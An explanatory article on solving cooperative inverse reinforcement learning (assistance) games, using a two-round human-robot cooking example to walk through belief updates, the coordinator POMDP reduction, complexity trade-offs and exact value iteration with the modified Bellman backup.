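# Solving assistance games by dynamic programming over beliefs

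## The game and the ideas needed to solve it

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working towards the same goal, which only the person knows. AI researchers use it to study how a machine should help someone whose wishes it has to infer. Solving the game means finding the pair of strategies, one for each player, that scores highest on average by the person's own standard. The usual method is dynamic programming, which calculates the value of the last decision and then works backwards to the first. In an assistance game, it has to do this for every belief the machine might have about the person's goal, which makes the problem hard.

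### The cooking game

In an example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), a human and a robot cook together. The human wants either a sandwich (1 meat, 2 bread) or a soup (1 meat, 1 bread, 2 tomatoes), and only she knows which. They have two rounds, and in each round each of them prepares one unit of one ingredient or does nothing. If they end up with exactly the ingredients for her meal, both receive a reward of 1; otherwise both receive 0. The human is not allowed to tell the robot which meal she wants. This rule represents the difficulty people have in saying precisely what they want.

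The two players can get at most four units in two rounds. Soup needs all four, so neither player can idle, while a sandwich needs three, so one of them has to idle once. The human cannot finish either meal alone. Meat is a sensible first choice for the robot because both recipes use it. The second round is harder because the right move depends on the recipe.

The general definition, from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, has eight ingredients of its own:

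| Symbol | Meaning | In the cooking game |
|---|---|---|
| S | the states of the world | how much meat, bread and tomato is ready, and which round it is |
| A^H | the human's actions | meat, bread, tomatoes, wait |
| A^R | the robot's actions | the same four |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | no chance involved: the amounts go up |
| Θ | the possible reward parameters | sandwich, soup |
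| R | the shared reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | 1 for completing the meal θ, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | the prior: a distribution over the starting state and θ | an empty kitchen, each meal with probability 1/2 |
| γ | the discount, between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards | 1, if a late meal is as good as an early one |

The starting state and θ are drawn from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. In each round, both see the current state, both act, and each sees what the other did. The robot can base its choice on the whole history of states and actions but, in this definition, not on the rewards, which would often reveal θ. The players want to maximise the expected sum of γ^t · R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; θ) over all rounds t.

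Papers differ in the order of moves and in how much θ contains. The robot went first when Malik and colleagues tried the game on volunteers, but in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) the human goes first, so that the robot can respond within the same round. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), θ is the complete plan of a house in the building game Minecraft, one of more than 10^400 possible plans.

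### Planning with a known recipe

If the robot knows the human wants soup, the two players have the same goal and the same information, so one planner could choose actions for both. Lazarski and Fisac describe the pair in this case as a "hive mind".

This leaves a Markov decision process (MDP), a planning problem in which the planner sees the whole state and the next state depends only on the present state and action. Here the state is the contents of the kitchen plus the round. A policy gives an action for each state. For example, it might have both players prepare tomatoes when one meat and one bread are ready. The value of a state is the expected discounted reward from there onwards. A kitchen with two portions of meat has value 0 because no recipe allows two and nobody can remove one.

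The Bellman equation ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over next states s′. With one round left and one meat and one bread ready, the best joint action is tomatoes from both players, and the state is worth 1. One step further back, the kitchen is empty. If the robot prepares meat and the human prepares bread, they reach the state worth 1, and no other pair of actions does better. The empty kitchen is therefore worth γ × 1, which is 0.95 if γ is 0.95. That backward sweep is dynamic programming. With only two rounds there is little to discount, and the sums below take γ as 1.

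### Planning with a belief

Suppose again that the robot doesn't know the recipe, and that the human picks ingredients based only on the kitchen and her recipe, without considering what the robot will infer from her choices. Malik and colleagues point out that the robot then faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single agent that can't see the whole state and gets observations instead. The hidden part of the state is the recipe, the observations are the human's actions, and the human is part of the environment.

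The robot copes by keeping a belief, a probability for each possible θ given everything it has seen. At the start its belief in sandwich is 0.5. After each human action a in state s it applies Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a | s, θ) · b(θ)

Here b is the old belief, b′ is the new one, and π_H(a | s, θ) is the probability that a human with parameter θ would take action a in state s. The sign ∝ means the results still need to be scaled to add up to 1.

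Suppose a human who wants soup picks meat, bread or tomatoes with probability 1/3 each, and one who wants a sandwich picks meat or bread with probability 1/2 each. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each meal and sees her prepare bread. Multiplying each prior belief by the probability of bread gives 0.5 × 1/2 = 1/4 for sandwich and 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/6 for soup. Normalizing gives a belief in sandwich of (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/6) = 0.6. Seeing meat would give the same result. Seeing tomatoes would make the robot certain that she wants soup, because a human who wants a sandwich never picks them.

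Suppose the robot believes with probability 0.6 that the human wants a sandwich and with probability 0.4 that she wants soup. The robot has prepared meat and she has prepared bread. In the last round, she will add something her recipe still lacks, either bread for a sandwich or tomatoes for soup. If the robot waits, the pair succeed when she wants a sandwich, with probability 0.6. If it adds tomatoes, they succeed when she wants soup, with probability 0.4. Waiting is better, so the value at this belief is 0.6, compared with 1 for a robot that knew the recipe. The Bellman equation still holds for such a problem once the belief is added to the visible state, but the planner must now compute a value for every belief between 0 and 1. With more recipes, the belief is a longer list of numbers, and the space to cover grows exponentially with the length of that list (the curse of dimensionality).

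This human could not help the robot much by choosing more carefully. If the robot starts with probability b that she wants a sandwich, seeing her choose bread raises it to 3b / (2 + b), which exceeds one half only when b exceeds 0.4. A robot that starts at 0.3 will still favour soup after she makes this sensible choice for a sandwich. Lazarski and Fisac prove a general version of this limit, which they call an inference ceiling. It occurs whenever every good action for one goal is also a good action for another.

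### Where the probabilities come from

The 1/3 and 1/2 are assumptions about a person. Such assumptions usually come from the Boltzmann-rational model, in which she chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β times its value). Better actions are more likely, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, took the model from psychology and econometrics, where it is a common case of the Luce choice rule.

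For example, suppose the human is in the last round and wants soup, one meat and one bread are ready, and the robot is about to add tomatoes. Tomatoes are worth 1 to her and the other three actions are worth 0. With β = 0 she chooses among the four actions uniformly at random, so she picks tomatoes with probability 0.25. This probability rises to 0.48 with β = 1 and 0.98 with β = 5. As β grows without limit, she picks only among the best actions, with equal probability when several tie, which is why the human above chose with probabilities 1/3 and 1/2.

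A finite β also keeps the robot's beliefs from falling to zero, which matters because Bayes' rule can never raise a belief from zero. Suppose that in the first round any ingredient in the human's recipe is worth 1 to her and any other is worth 0, and that β is 2.5. A human who wants a sandwich then reaches for tomatoes by mistake about 4% of the time. Seeing her do so lowers the robot's belief in sandwich to about 0.10, but that belief can rise again if her later actions fit making a sandwich.

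*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses another way to model how the human chooses actions. It lists every valid policy for a goal, gives each the same weight, and averages them to get the probability of an action. This avoids committing to one account of how she chooses, though equal weights are still an assumption about her.

### Why the two players need one solution

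To read a single action, the robot has to know how likely that action would be under every recipe, including the one she does not want. The same slice of bread, seen by a robot with the same prior, can mean anything at all:

| What she does if she wants a sandwich | What she does if she wants soup | Belief in sandwich after bread |
|---|---|---|
| meat or bread, evenly | meat, bread or tomatoes, evenly | 0.6 |
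| bread | tomatoes | 1 |
| bread | bread | 0.5 |
| waits | bread | 0 |

If the human's policy is fixed, this only requires an accurate model of it. But a human who knows that the robot is learning has good reason to change her policy. In the solution that Malik and colleagues computed, the robot prepares meat first, and the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would not help someone cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it which meal to make. With one meat ready, both players can then add bread in the second round. Malik and colleagues report that the joint solution always produced the right meal across versions of the game with three ingredients and different numbers of recipes. They also report that the pair failed up to half the time when the human acted as though alone and the robot interpreted her actions on that assumption.

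This makes the problem circular. The robot's belief depends on the human's policy, which supplies the probabilities in Bayes' rule, and the robot's actions depend on its belief. The value to the human of each of her actions depends on what the robot will do next, so her policy also depends on the robot's. The planner therefore can't treat her as a fixed part of the environment and then solve for the robot, because her behaviour changes with the plan being evaluated. Fisac and colleagues explain this using the Bellman equation. In an ordinary POMDP, the rule for updating beliefs is given in advance, whereas here it depends on the value function that the planner is trying to compute. They solve for the update rule and the value function together, looking at each step for a human policy and an interpretation of that policy by the robot that are consistent with each other.

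The second and fourth rows of the table are both codes that let a pair always make the right meal, provided both players use the same one. If she uses the second while the robot assumes the fourth, she prepares bread for her sandwich and the robot starts on the soup. An optimal pair of policies is therefore the best that two players can do if they agree on it beforehand, which is a lot to ask of a person who has just met a robot. Fisac and colleagues also assume that she can work out the robot's current belief, at least roughly. Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, call that assumption unrealistic and have her estimate the belief instead.

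### Where the framework came from

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, set out the first half of the idea as hidden-goal MDPs. An assistant sees the state and a person's actions but not her goal, which comes from a known list, such as the dishes she might cook or the folders she might want to open on her computer. She is the human described above who ignores the robot. She follows a fixed policy, which may be a bad one, and the assistant plans around it.

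Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player. They called their version cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), after inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. They used a small example to show that the human's best policy is not always to act as an expert working alone would. In the example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

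When θ is 0.49, two staples earn 1.02 and one of each item earns 1.00, so an expert working alone makes two staples. A robot that assumes she is acting this way learns only that θ is below one half. Its mean estimate is then 0.25, and it makes 90 staples, which earn 45.9. If she gives up 0.02 and makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each and earns 50. Her two choices earn the same total when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, the other break-even point is 51/92. Between those two points, she does better by giving up a little reward to inform the robot.

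The broader name "assistance games" came later. Hadfield-Menell's *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) treats CIRL as the base case of this class, and Laidlaw and colleagues credit both earlier papers with introducing it. Both treatments of the human are still in use. Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of her and look for the robot's best response. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a variant where θ can change from round to round. In it, both sides learn, because they start without a common language and have to work out how to communicate by watching each other act. The human's actions also have to earn reward and carry information at the same time. For the original game, where θ stays fixed, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already resolved the circularity by giving both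 players' choices to an imagined coordinator that sees only what both players see.

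## Turning the two-player game into a one-agent planning problem

A solver can turn an assistance game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker in two ways. It can plan the human's actions together with the robot's, as the coordinator does, or it can treat a model of her behavior as part of the environment and plan only the robot's actions. Existing POMDP algorithms work on both POMDPs. The coordinator's plan is the best that any pair of players could do, and it includes instructions for the human, while the robot-only plan is the best a robot can do with a person who behaves as the model predicts.

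Robot-only models have become prominent in research on computer interfaces. In *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) argue for starting with two agents and simplifying afterwards, because a single-agent model leaves no way to adapt to a user who is planning around the system. Some simplification is unavoidable, since their general two-agent model is computationally infeasible to solve. They count CIRL among its restricted versions.

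### Planning for both players at once

The coordinator sees the kitchen and everything the two players have done, but not the recipe. It can't simply tell the human to add tomatoes, because that would ruin a sandwich. Instead it gives her a decision rule, a table with one action for each recipe, and she looks up the recipe she wants. The robot has no private information, so the coordinator just gives it an action. Malik and colleagues spell out the resulting POMDP:

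- The hidden state is the pair (s, θ). The coordinator can see s, so it is uncertain only about θ.
- The action is a pair (δ, a^R), where δ is a decision rule that assigns the human the action δ(θ), and a^R is the robot's action.
- The observation is the human's last action, which comes with a view of the new world state.

To be a POMDP, the problem needs fixed probabilities for what happens next, given the hidden state and the action. Here they are

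P(s′, a^H | s, θ, δ, a^R) = T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) if a^H = δ(θ), and 0 otherwise.

This removes the circularity, because the coordinator has chosen the decision rule itself and so knows exactly what each action means. After seeing a^H, it rules out every recipe for which δ prescribes something else and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s, b) = max over δ and a^R of Σ b(θ) · [ R(s, δ(θ), a^R; θ) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, δ(θ), a^R) · V(s′, b′) ]

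where the outer sum runs over θ, the inner one over s′, and b′ is the belief after the action δ(θ).

In the two-round cooking game, suppose the coordinator has the robot prepare meat and gives the human the rule "bread for either recipe". Her action then reveals nothing about the recipe, and the belief stays at 0.5. In the last round the robot has to add tomatoes for soup and must not add them for a sandwich, so this opening is worth 0.5. If the rule is instead "bread for a sandwich, tomatoes for soup", the belief goes to 0 or 1, the players can finish either meal, and the opening is worth 1. Eight of the coordinator's 64 possible openings are worth 1. The robot starts with meat in three of these and with bread in the other five.

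### Why the coordinator can do no better or worse than the players

In their Theorem 1, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce any CIRL game with world states S and reward parameters Θ to a single-agent POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states. For every pair of policies in the game, some policy in the POMDP earns the same sum of discounted rewards.

The idea comes from control theory. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) studies teams of controllers that share only part of what they know, as in a sensor network. In its smallest example, two controllers each see one shared bit and one private bit, and each chooses between two actions. A strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 strategies and the pair has 16 × 16 = 256. A coordinator that sees the shared bit can treat the bit's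 two values as separate problems. For each value, it chooses how each controller should respond to its private bit, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 options, so it evaluates 32 options in total instead of 256.

The proof for many rounds has the same structure. In an assistance game, the shared information is the history h of states and actions, and the private information is θ. For any pair of policies π_H and π_R, the coordinator can choose the decision rule δ(θ) = π_H(h, θ) and the robot action π_R(h) after each history h. The players then act exactly as they would under π_H and π_R, whatever θ is.

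Conversely, two players can achieve the score of any coordinator policy by each running a private copy of the coordinator. The copies receive the same history, so they produce the same δ and the same a^R. The human looks up her own θ in δ, and the robot carries out a^R. The players need no actual coordinator and no messages beyond their visible actions. Since the equivalence holds in both directions, the best coordinator policy and the best pair of policies have the same value.

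Corollary 1 of the CIRL paper follows from this. An optimal policy for a POMDP needs only the belief over hidden states, and here the only hidden part is θ. So there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's policy depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the human's depends only on those and θ itself. The human has to track the robot's belief because it determines which decision rule applies. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the same paper for a stronger claim, that some optimal human policy needs only s and θ, but the corollary doesn't establish this. If chance can lead to the same state with the robot either informed or uninformed about θ, the human may need to teach the robot when it is uninformed and work on the task when it is informed.

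The hidden state in the theorem stays small because θ is the human's only private information, and she learns it once, at the start. In a general Dec-POMDP, each player keeps making private observations, and the coordinator's hidden state must include all of them. If two players each receive one of four private signals per round, then after ten rounds each has about a million possible histories, which makes about a trillion combinations. In the cooking game, the number of states is multiplied only by the number of possible recipes, however long the game lasts.

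### The saving and the price

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use complexity classes to describe how much easier the one-agent problem is. General Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, which means they are as hard as any problem in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. General algorithms for them take doubly exponential time. Finite-horizon POMDPs are complete for PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the problem's size. PSPACE lies inside NEXP, but it limits memory rather than time, so a problem in it can still take far too long to solve.

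The price of the reduction is a much larger set of actions. A decision rule makes a separate choice for each reward parameter, so there are |A^H|^|Θ| rules. The coordinator can combine each one with any robot action, which gives

|A^H|^|Θ| · |A^R|

actions in all. With four actions per player and two recipes, this is 4² × 4 = 64. (Hadfield-Menell prints 32 for this example, but the formula beside it gives 64.) With six recipes it is 4⁶ × 4 = 16,384. Adding four recipes has tripled the number of hidden states and multiplied the number of actions by 256. Exact POMDP algorithms scale badly with the number of actions, so applying them directly works only for very small games, although Malik and colleagues later found a backup that avoids listing the rules.

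Some of the difficulty remains even when one planner chooses both players' policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a repeated game in which the assistant responds to the human's action within each round. With six possible preferences and four actions per player, a single round has 4⁶ × 4⁴ = 1,048,576 joint policies. They prove that no such planner with polynomial running time per round can guarantee, over the long run, more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed joint policy earns, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in the class NP. They also give an algorithm that achieves this fraction.

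### Making the human part of the environment

The robot-only route starts from a fixed human policy π_H(a^H | s, θ). Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that finding the robot's best response to such a policy is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP, which they call an assistance POMDP. Its probabilities are

P(s′, a^H | s, θ, a^R) = π_H(a^H | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R).

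The hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues is the same idea with the players taking turns.

| | Coordinator POMDP | Assistance POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (s, θ) | (s, θ) |
| Action | a decision rule and a robot action | a robot action |
| Observation | the human's last action | the human's last action |
| Source of the human's policy | the planner computes it | the modeller supplies it |
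| Actions with two recipes | 64 | 4 |
| Actions with six recipes | 16,384 | 4 |

For large problems, the assistance POMDP may be the only practical choice. In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, a decision rule would be a table with more than 10^400 rows, each containing one of over 20,000 actions.

Even so, the worst case is no easier than for POMDPs in general. Fern and colleagues prove that hidden-goal MDPs are PSPACE-complete even when actions have no random effects, although ordinary POMDPs without randomness are only NP-complete. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem in which the human secretly picks one clause of a formula and the two players take turns setting variables to true or false, with the human choosing at random. The assistant earns 1 if the hidden clause ends up true. It can be certain of earning 1 only if it can make every clause true whatever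 the human does, and deciding whether it can is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological", because the human's actions reveal practically nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. People's actions usually reveal more when they are cooking or looking for a file.

The bigger loss is that the pair makes the right meal less often. Suppose the human ignores the robot and, in each round, picks uniformly at random from the ingredients her recipe still lacks. The robot's best response is to start with bread, because a sandwich can use a second slice, whereas a second portion of meat ruins both meals. If the robot then waits whenever she has started with meat or bread, she always gets a sandwich when she wants one. When she wants soup, she gets it only if she starts with tomatoes (probability 1/3) and the two players then add different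 missing ingredients (probability 1/2). Overall, they make the right meal with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 7/12, or about 0.58, whereas the coordinator's plan always succeeds.

A fixed human can still be a good teacher if the modeller chooses her policy well. Suppose she starts with bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup, and otherwise behaves as before. The robot's best response now succeeds with probability 3/4. If she also always chooses bread when both bread and tomatoes are missing, a robot that starts with meat always succeeds. But the planner can't discover this policy for her, because it searches only over the robot's behaviour. She also won't adapt her teaching to the robot's plan, as a person might after noticing what the robot responds to.

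Nayyar and colleagues warn that alternating best responses generally doesn't find the best pair of policies. This procedure computes the robot's best response to the human, then hers to the robot, and so on until neither changes, so each step is a one-agent problem. In the cooking game, it can end with a robot that always makes soup. A human who wants a sandwich can't get one whatever she does, so she loses nothing by starting with tomatoes. If she starts with tomatoes whichever recipe she wants, the robot learns nothing and can't do better than soup. Neither player can improve alone, yet they succeed only half the time. Hadfield-Menell proves that CIRL games can have such inferior pairs of mutual best responses. The coordinator avoids them because it changes both policies at once.

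Still, the coordinator's higher score is achievable only if people follow their part of the joint policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both actors to follow a set policy is "clearly infeasible in reality", though they suggest that optimal policy pairs could help train people to be better teachers. For untrained users, it is safer to start with an accurate model of what they already do. The coordinator's score then shows how much training them might help.

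### Assumptions to check before using the reduction

In the proof, each player runs a copy of the same coordinator, so the proof fails if anything makes the copies disagree. The players need a common prior, for example. With six recipes and four actions, at least two recipes must share a first action, and the best grouping can depend on how likely each recipe is. Two players with different priors may group the recipes differently, and the robot will then misread the human's action.

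Both players also have to see each other's actions. If a camera misses what the human did, she knows something about the past that the robot doesn't, and the hidden state has to include it. If the players instead share their observations and actions after a fixed delay, as in the model of Nayyar and colleagues, the coordinator only has to add to the hidden state those not yet shared. A human who can't see everything the robot sees causes a different problem, discussed later with wrong models of people.

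The two players have to agree on a joint policy before the human learns θ. The cooking game has eight perfect openings, and players who choose different ones can fail to make the right meal, as with the two codes for bread. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore distinguish computing an optimal pair of policies from solving the game in practice, and they leave how to choose among several optimal pairs to later work.

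Finally, θ must stay fixed during the game. If it changes with known probabilities, a coordinator can still plan, because the general model of Nayyar and colleagues allows hidden quantities to change. But in every round the coordinator has to update its belief for the possible change in θ as well as for the human's action. If nobody knows how preferences will change, the POMDP's transition probabilities cannot be specified, and the players have to learn from repeated rounds instead, as in the game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues.

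## Running exact value iteration over beliefs

Even with two recipes there are infinitely many beliefs, so a solver can't store a value for each one. It can store plans instead, because a game with a limited number of rounds has finitely many plans, and the value of each plan at a given belief is easy to compute. Exact value iteration builds the plans backwards from the last round and deletes those the robot never needs.

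### What a plan is worth

A conditional plan tells the robot what to do now and which plan to follow after each action the human might take. It is a pair σ = (a^R, v), where a^R is the robot's action and v(a^H) is the plan it follows if the human does a^H. For example, the robot could prepare meat now, then copy the human if she prepares bread or tomatoes, and otherwise do nothing. In the last round, a plan is a single action. If state transitions are random, the plan must also branch on the new state.

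The alpha-vector of a plan lists its expected reward for each combination of world state and recipe. Because both players can see the kitchen, a solver can keep a separate set of vectors for each state of the kitchen, with one entry per recipe. Suppose that one meat and one bread are ready, one round is left, and the human will complete her meal if a single action can do it. The robot's four plans then have these vectors:

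| Robot's action | Value if she wants a sandwich | Value if she wants soup |
|---|---|---|
| waits | 1 | 0 |
| bread | 1 | 0 |
| tomatoes | 0 | 1 |
| meat | 0 | 0 |

Bread and waiting are equally good for a sandwich because the human can add the second slice herself or leave it to the robot.

Let b be the robot's belief in sandwich. Waiting is worth b · 1 + (1 − b) · 0 = b, and tomatoes are worth 1 − b. Each plan is a straight line when plotted against b. The robot picks whichever plan is best at its current belief, so the value is the larger of b and 1 − b. Its graph is a V with its lowest point at b = 0.5, where the value is 0.5. With three recipes the lines become planes, and the general formula is

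V(s, b) = max over σ of Σ b(θ) · α_σ(s, θ)

where the sum runs over θ. The value function is the upper surface of finitely many linear functions, so a finite list of vectors gives its exact height at every belief.

An upper surface of this kind is convex, meaning that it never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Information can therefore help the robot but can't hurt it on average. At b = 0.5 the robot succeeds half the time. If it could learn the recipe first, its belief would move to 0 or 1, and its value would be 1 either way. A smaller hint may not help. If the belief starts at 0.8 and a hint moves it to 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability, the robot waits in both cases, and its average value stays at 0.8.

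### Building plans and deleting them

The solver starts with the last round, which has one plan per robot action. To move back a round, it combines each robot action with every way of assigning a later plan to each human action. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025), a paper on planning with several possible models of the world, builds its vectors the same way.

If the human follows a known policy π_H, the entries of the new vector are

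α_σ(s, θ) = Σ π_H(a^H | s, θ) · [ R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) · α_v(a^H)(s′, θ) ]

where the outer sum runs over her actions, the inner one runs over next states, and α_v(a^H) is the vector of the plan that follows a^H. This is the standard backup for a fixed human. No belief appears in it. The solver computes each entry as though it knew θ, and uses the belief only when it compares finished plans.

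The hard part is the number of plans. If k plans are available for the next round, there are |A^R| · k^|A^H| plans for the current one. In the cooking game, the four last-round actions give 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 two-round plans. A third round would bring the total to more than four trillion if the solver deleted nothing. *Neural Value Iteration* (2025) gives the cost of one such backup for a general POMDP as

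O( |V| · |A| · |Ω| · |S|² + |A| · |S| · |V|^|Ω| )

where V is the current set of vectors and Ω is the set of observations. The number of observations is in the exponent, which limits this plain form of value iteration to very small problems with few rounds.

Pruning reduces the number of vectors the solver has to keep. In the table above, the line for meat is never higher than the others, so the solver can delete it. Bread and waiting have the same line, so it needs only one of them. A vector can also be redundant when no single alternative beats it everywhere. Suppose a plan has the robot wait with probability 0.4, add tomatoes with probability 0.4 and add meat with probability 0.2. Its vector is (0.4, 0.4), which beats waiting when b is below 0.4 and beats tomatoes when b is above 0.6. The solver can still delete it, because the upper surface never falls below 0.5, so at every belief either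 waiting or tomatoes is better.

A solver can catch such cases with a linear program, which optimises a linear objective under linear constraints. The program finds the belief at which a given plan beats all the others by the widest margin. If that margin isn't positive, the solver deletes the plan.

In the cooking game, pruning the last round separately for each state of the kitchen leaves two useful plans when one meat and one bread are ready, and one in every other state. The solver then builds only six two-round plans instead of 1,024. Two start with meat, two with bread, one with tomatoes and one with waiting.

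### Choosing the human's action separately for each recipe

The standard backup requires a policy for the human. In the coordinator's version of the problem, the planner must also choose that policy, so it would have to score every robot plan against each of the 16 decision rules, or 4,096 rules with six recipes.

Malik and colleagues avoid this by fixing the robot's plan first. Once the robot's replies are fixed, its beliefs no longer affect what happens. The human knows θ, so she faces an ordinary decision with no hidden information. If she takes action a^H, the pair can expect

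Q(s, θ, a^H, σ) = R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) · α_v(a^H)(s′, θ)

At belief b, a decision rule δ therefore earns Σ b(θ) · Q(s, θ, δ(θ), σ). Each entry of the rule appears in exactly one term of this sum. What she would do if she wanted soup has no effect on the sandwich term, so the planner can choose the best action for each recipe separately:

max over δ of Σ b(θ) · Q(s, θ, δ(θ), σ) = Σ b(θ) · max over a^H of Q(s, θ, a^H, σ)

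The maximum over whole rules has moved inside the sum and become a maximum over single actions. The modified backup is

α_σ(s, θ) = max over a^H of Q(s, θ, a^H, σ)

Malik and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state, so in their version R(s) is outside the maximum. For each robot plan and state, the solver now computes 8 numbers for two recipes, or 24 for six. The human's best actions are the same at every belief, because b(θ) is never negative and only scales the terms, so one vector per robot plan is enough.

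The same step would fail in the coordinator's Bellman equation, where the next round is worth V(s′, b′). The new belief b′ depends on the whole rule, since bread is evidence for a sandwich only if she would have done something else for soup. Fixing the robot's replies removes b′ from the calculation. The solver still has to consider both recipes together when it compares robot plans, because a single reply to bread has to serve every recipe for which she might prepare bread.

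Malik and colleagues prove that value iteration with the modified backup finds an optimal policy for any CIRL game (Theorem 1). This holds because the human can compute her Q-values from the alpha-vectors and the maximum always keeps her best action, so the backup never discards an optimal choice. They also prove that the modification cuts the time and memory for one step of value iteration by a factor of order |A^H|^|Θ| (Theorem 2). The time for one step is proportional to the number of actions, which falls from |A^H|^|Θ| · |A^R| to |A^R|.

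Earlier Dec-POMDP solvers also discarded unreasonable strategies for the other players. Malik and colleagues point out that those methods rely on heuristics and do not guarantee an exponential saving.

Their full algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start at the horizon with a set of trivial plans.
2. Move back one round and save the current set as the plans available for the next round.
3. List every new plan: each robot action, combined with each way of assigning a saved plan to each human action.
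4. For each new plan, each world state and each θ, compute Q for all the human's actions.
5. Fill in that entry of the alpha-vector. For a perfectly rational human, this is the largest of the Q-values.
6. Prune the set of plans.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the first round is done.
8. Choose the plan with the highest value at the starting belief, and return its first action.

It is worth also saving the human's best action for each θ in step 5, because otherwise the output contains only the robot's half of the solution.

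### The cooking game by hand

Take the plan in which the robot prepares meat first and then answers tomatoes with bread, bread with waiting, and waiting with bread. If the human also prepares meat, the kitchen has two portions and both meals are ruined, so the robot's reply doesn't matter. With γ equal to 1, her Q-values for the first round are:

| Her first action | Kitchen after round one | Robot's reply | Q if she wants a sandwich | Q if she wants soup |
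|---|---|---|---|---|
| tomatoes | 1 meat, 1 tomatoes | bread | 0 | 1 |
| bread | 1 meat, 1 bread | waits | 1 | 0 |
| waits | 1 meat | bread | 1 | 0 |
| meat | 2 meat | anything | 0 | 0 |

If tomatoes go in first, for example, and the robot then adds bread, the soup needs only one more portion of tomatoes, which the human adds. A sandwich is no longer possible because it can't contain tomatoes.

The modified backup takes the largest number in each Q column. Both maxima are 1, so the plan's alpha-vector is (1, 1). The plan is worth b + (1 − b) = 1 at every belief, and no plan can do better. The upper surface for the empty kitchen is therefore flat, and the value doesn't depend on the robot's initial belief. With a discount of 0.95 and a reward that arrives after the second round, the value would be 0.95² = 0.9025, the maximum Malik and colleagues report in one of their cooking experiments.

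To check the result without the modified backup, one can try all 16 decision rules against this robot plan at a belief of 0.5. Two rules, "bread for a sandwich, tomatoes for soup" and "wait for a sandwich, tomatoes for soup", always produce the right meal. Eight produce it for only one of the two recipes and score 0.5. The other six always fail.

### More than one optimal pair

A human who wants a sandwich therefore does equally well whether she prepares bread or waits. In the solution that Malik and colleagues report, she waits, which they explain by saying that preparing an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot. That is true of a robot that assumes she acts as though she were alone, but a robot following the plan above can infer her goal equally well from either action.

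This tie is harmless because the robot's plan covers both actions. Ties between robot plans are more dangerous. Four of the six two-round plans left after pruning the last round have the vector (1, 1), as do 224 of the full 1,024. A solver needs only one plan for each vector, so the one it keeps may depend only on the order in which it lists them.

Players who keep different plans can misread each other, as with the two codes for bread. Suppose the robot follows the plan above, while the human's copy of the solver has kept a plan that also starts with meat but treats bread as a request for soup. They then make the right meal only half the time.

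*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of replacing a team with one planner. The replacement preserves the best achievable value but loses the information about which of several optimal joint actions each player will choose. The usual remedy is to have both players run the same solver with the same tie-breaking rule. This works for two robots, but a person would have to be told the plan, or the robot would need a plan that works for as many of her sensible choices as possible.

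### A human who makes mistakes

The modified backup can also help with choosing such a plan, because it doesn't require a perfectly rational human. It only requires that her action probabilities depend on her Q-values. The Boltzmann version replaces the maximum in step 5 with an average:

α_σ(s, θ) = Σ π_H(a^H) · Q(s, θ, a^H, σ), where π_H(a^H) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, θ, a^H, σ))

Fisac and colleagues had already combined a Boltzmann-rational model of the human with value iteration, but on a discrete set of beliefs. Malik and colleagues note that this method doesn't guarantee an optimal solution, and that their own backup works with many other models of human choice.

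In the cooking game, the perfect plans no longer have equal value when the human is Boltzmann-rational. With β = 5, she completes a meal in the last round with probability 0.98 if exactly one action completes it. Under the plan that starts with meat, two of her first actions lead to a sandwich but only one leads to soup. The plan's alpha-vector is about (0.973, 0.959), so its expected value at a belief of 0.5 is about 0.966.

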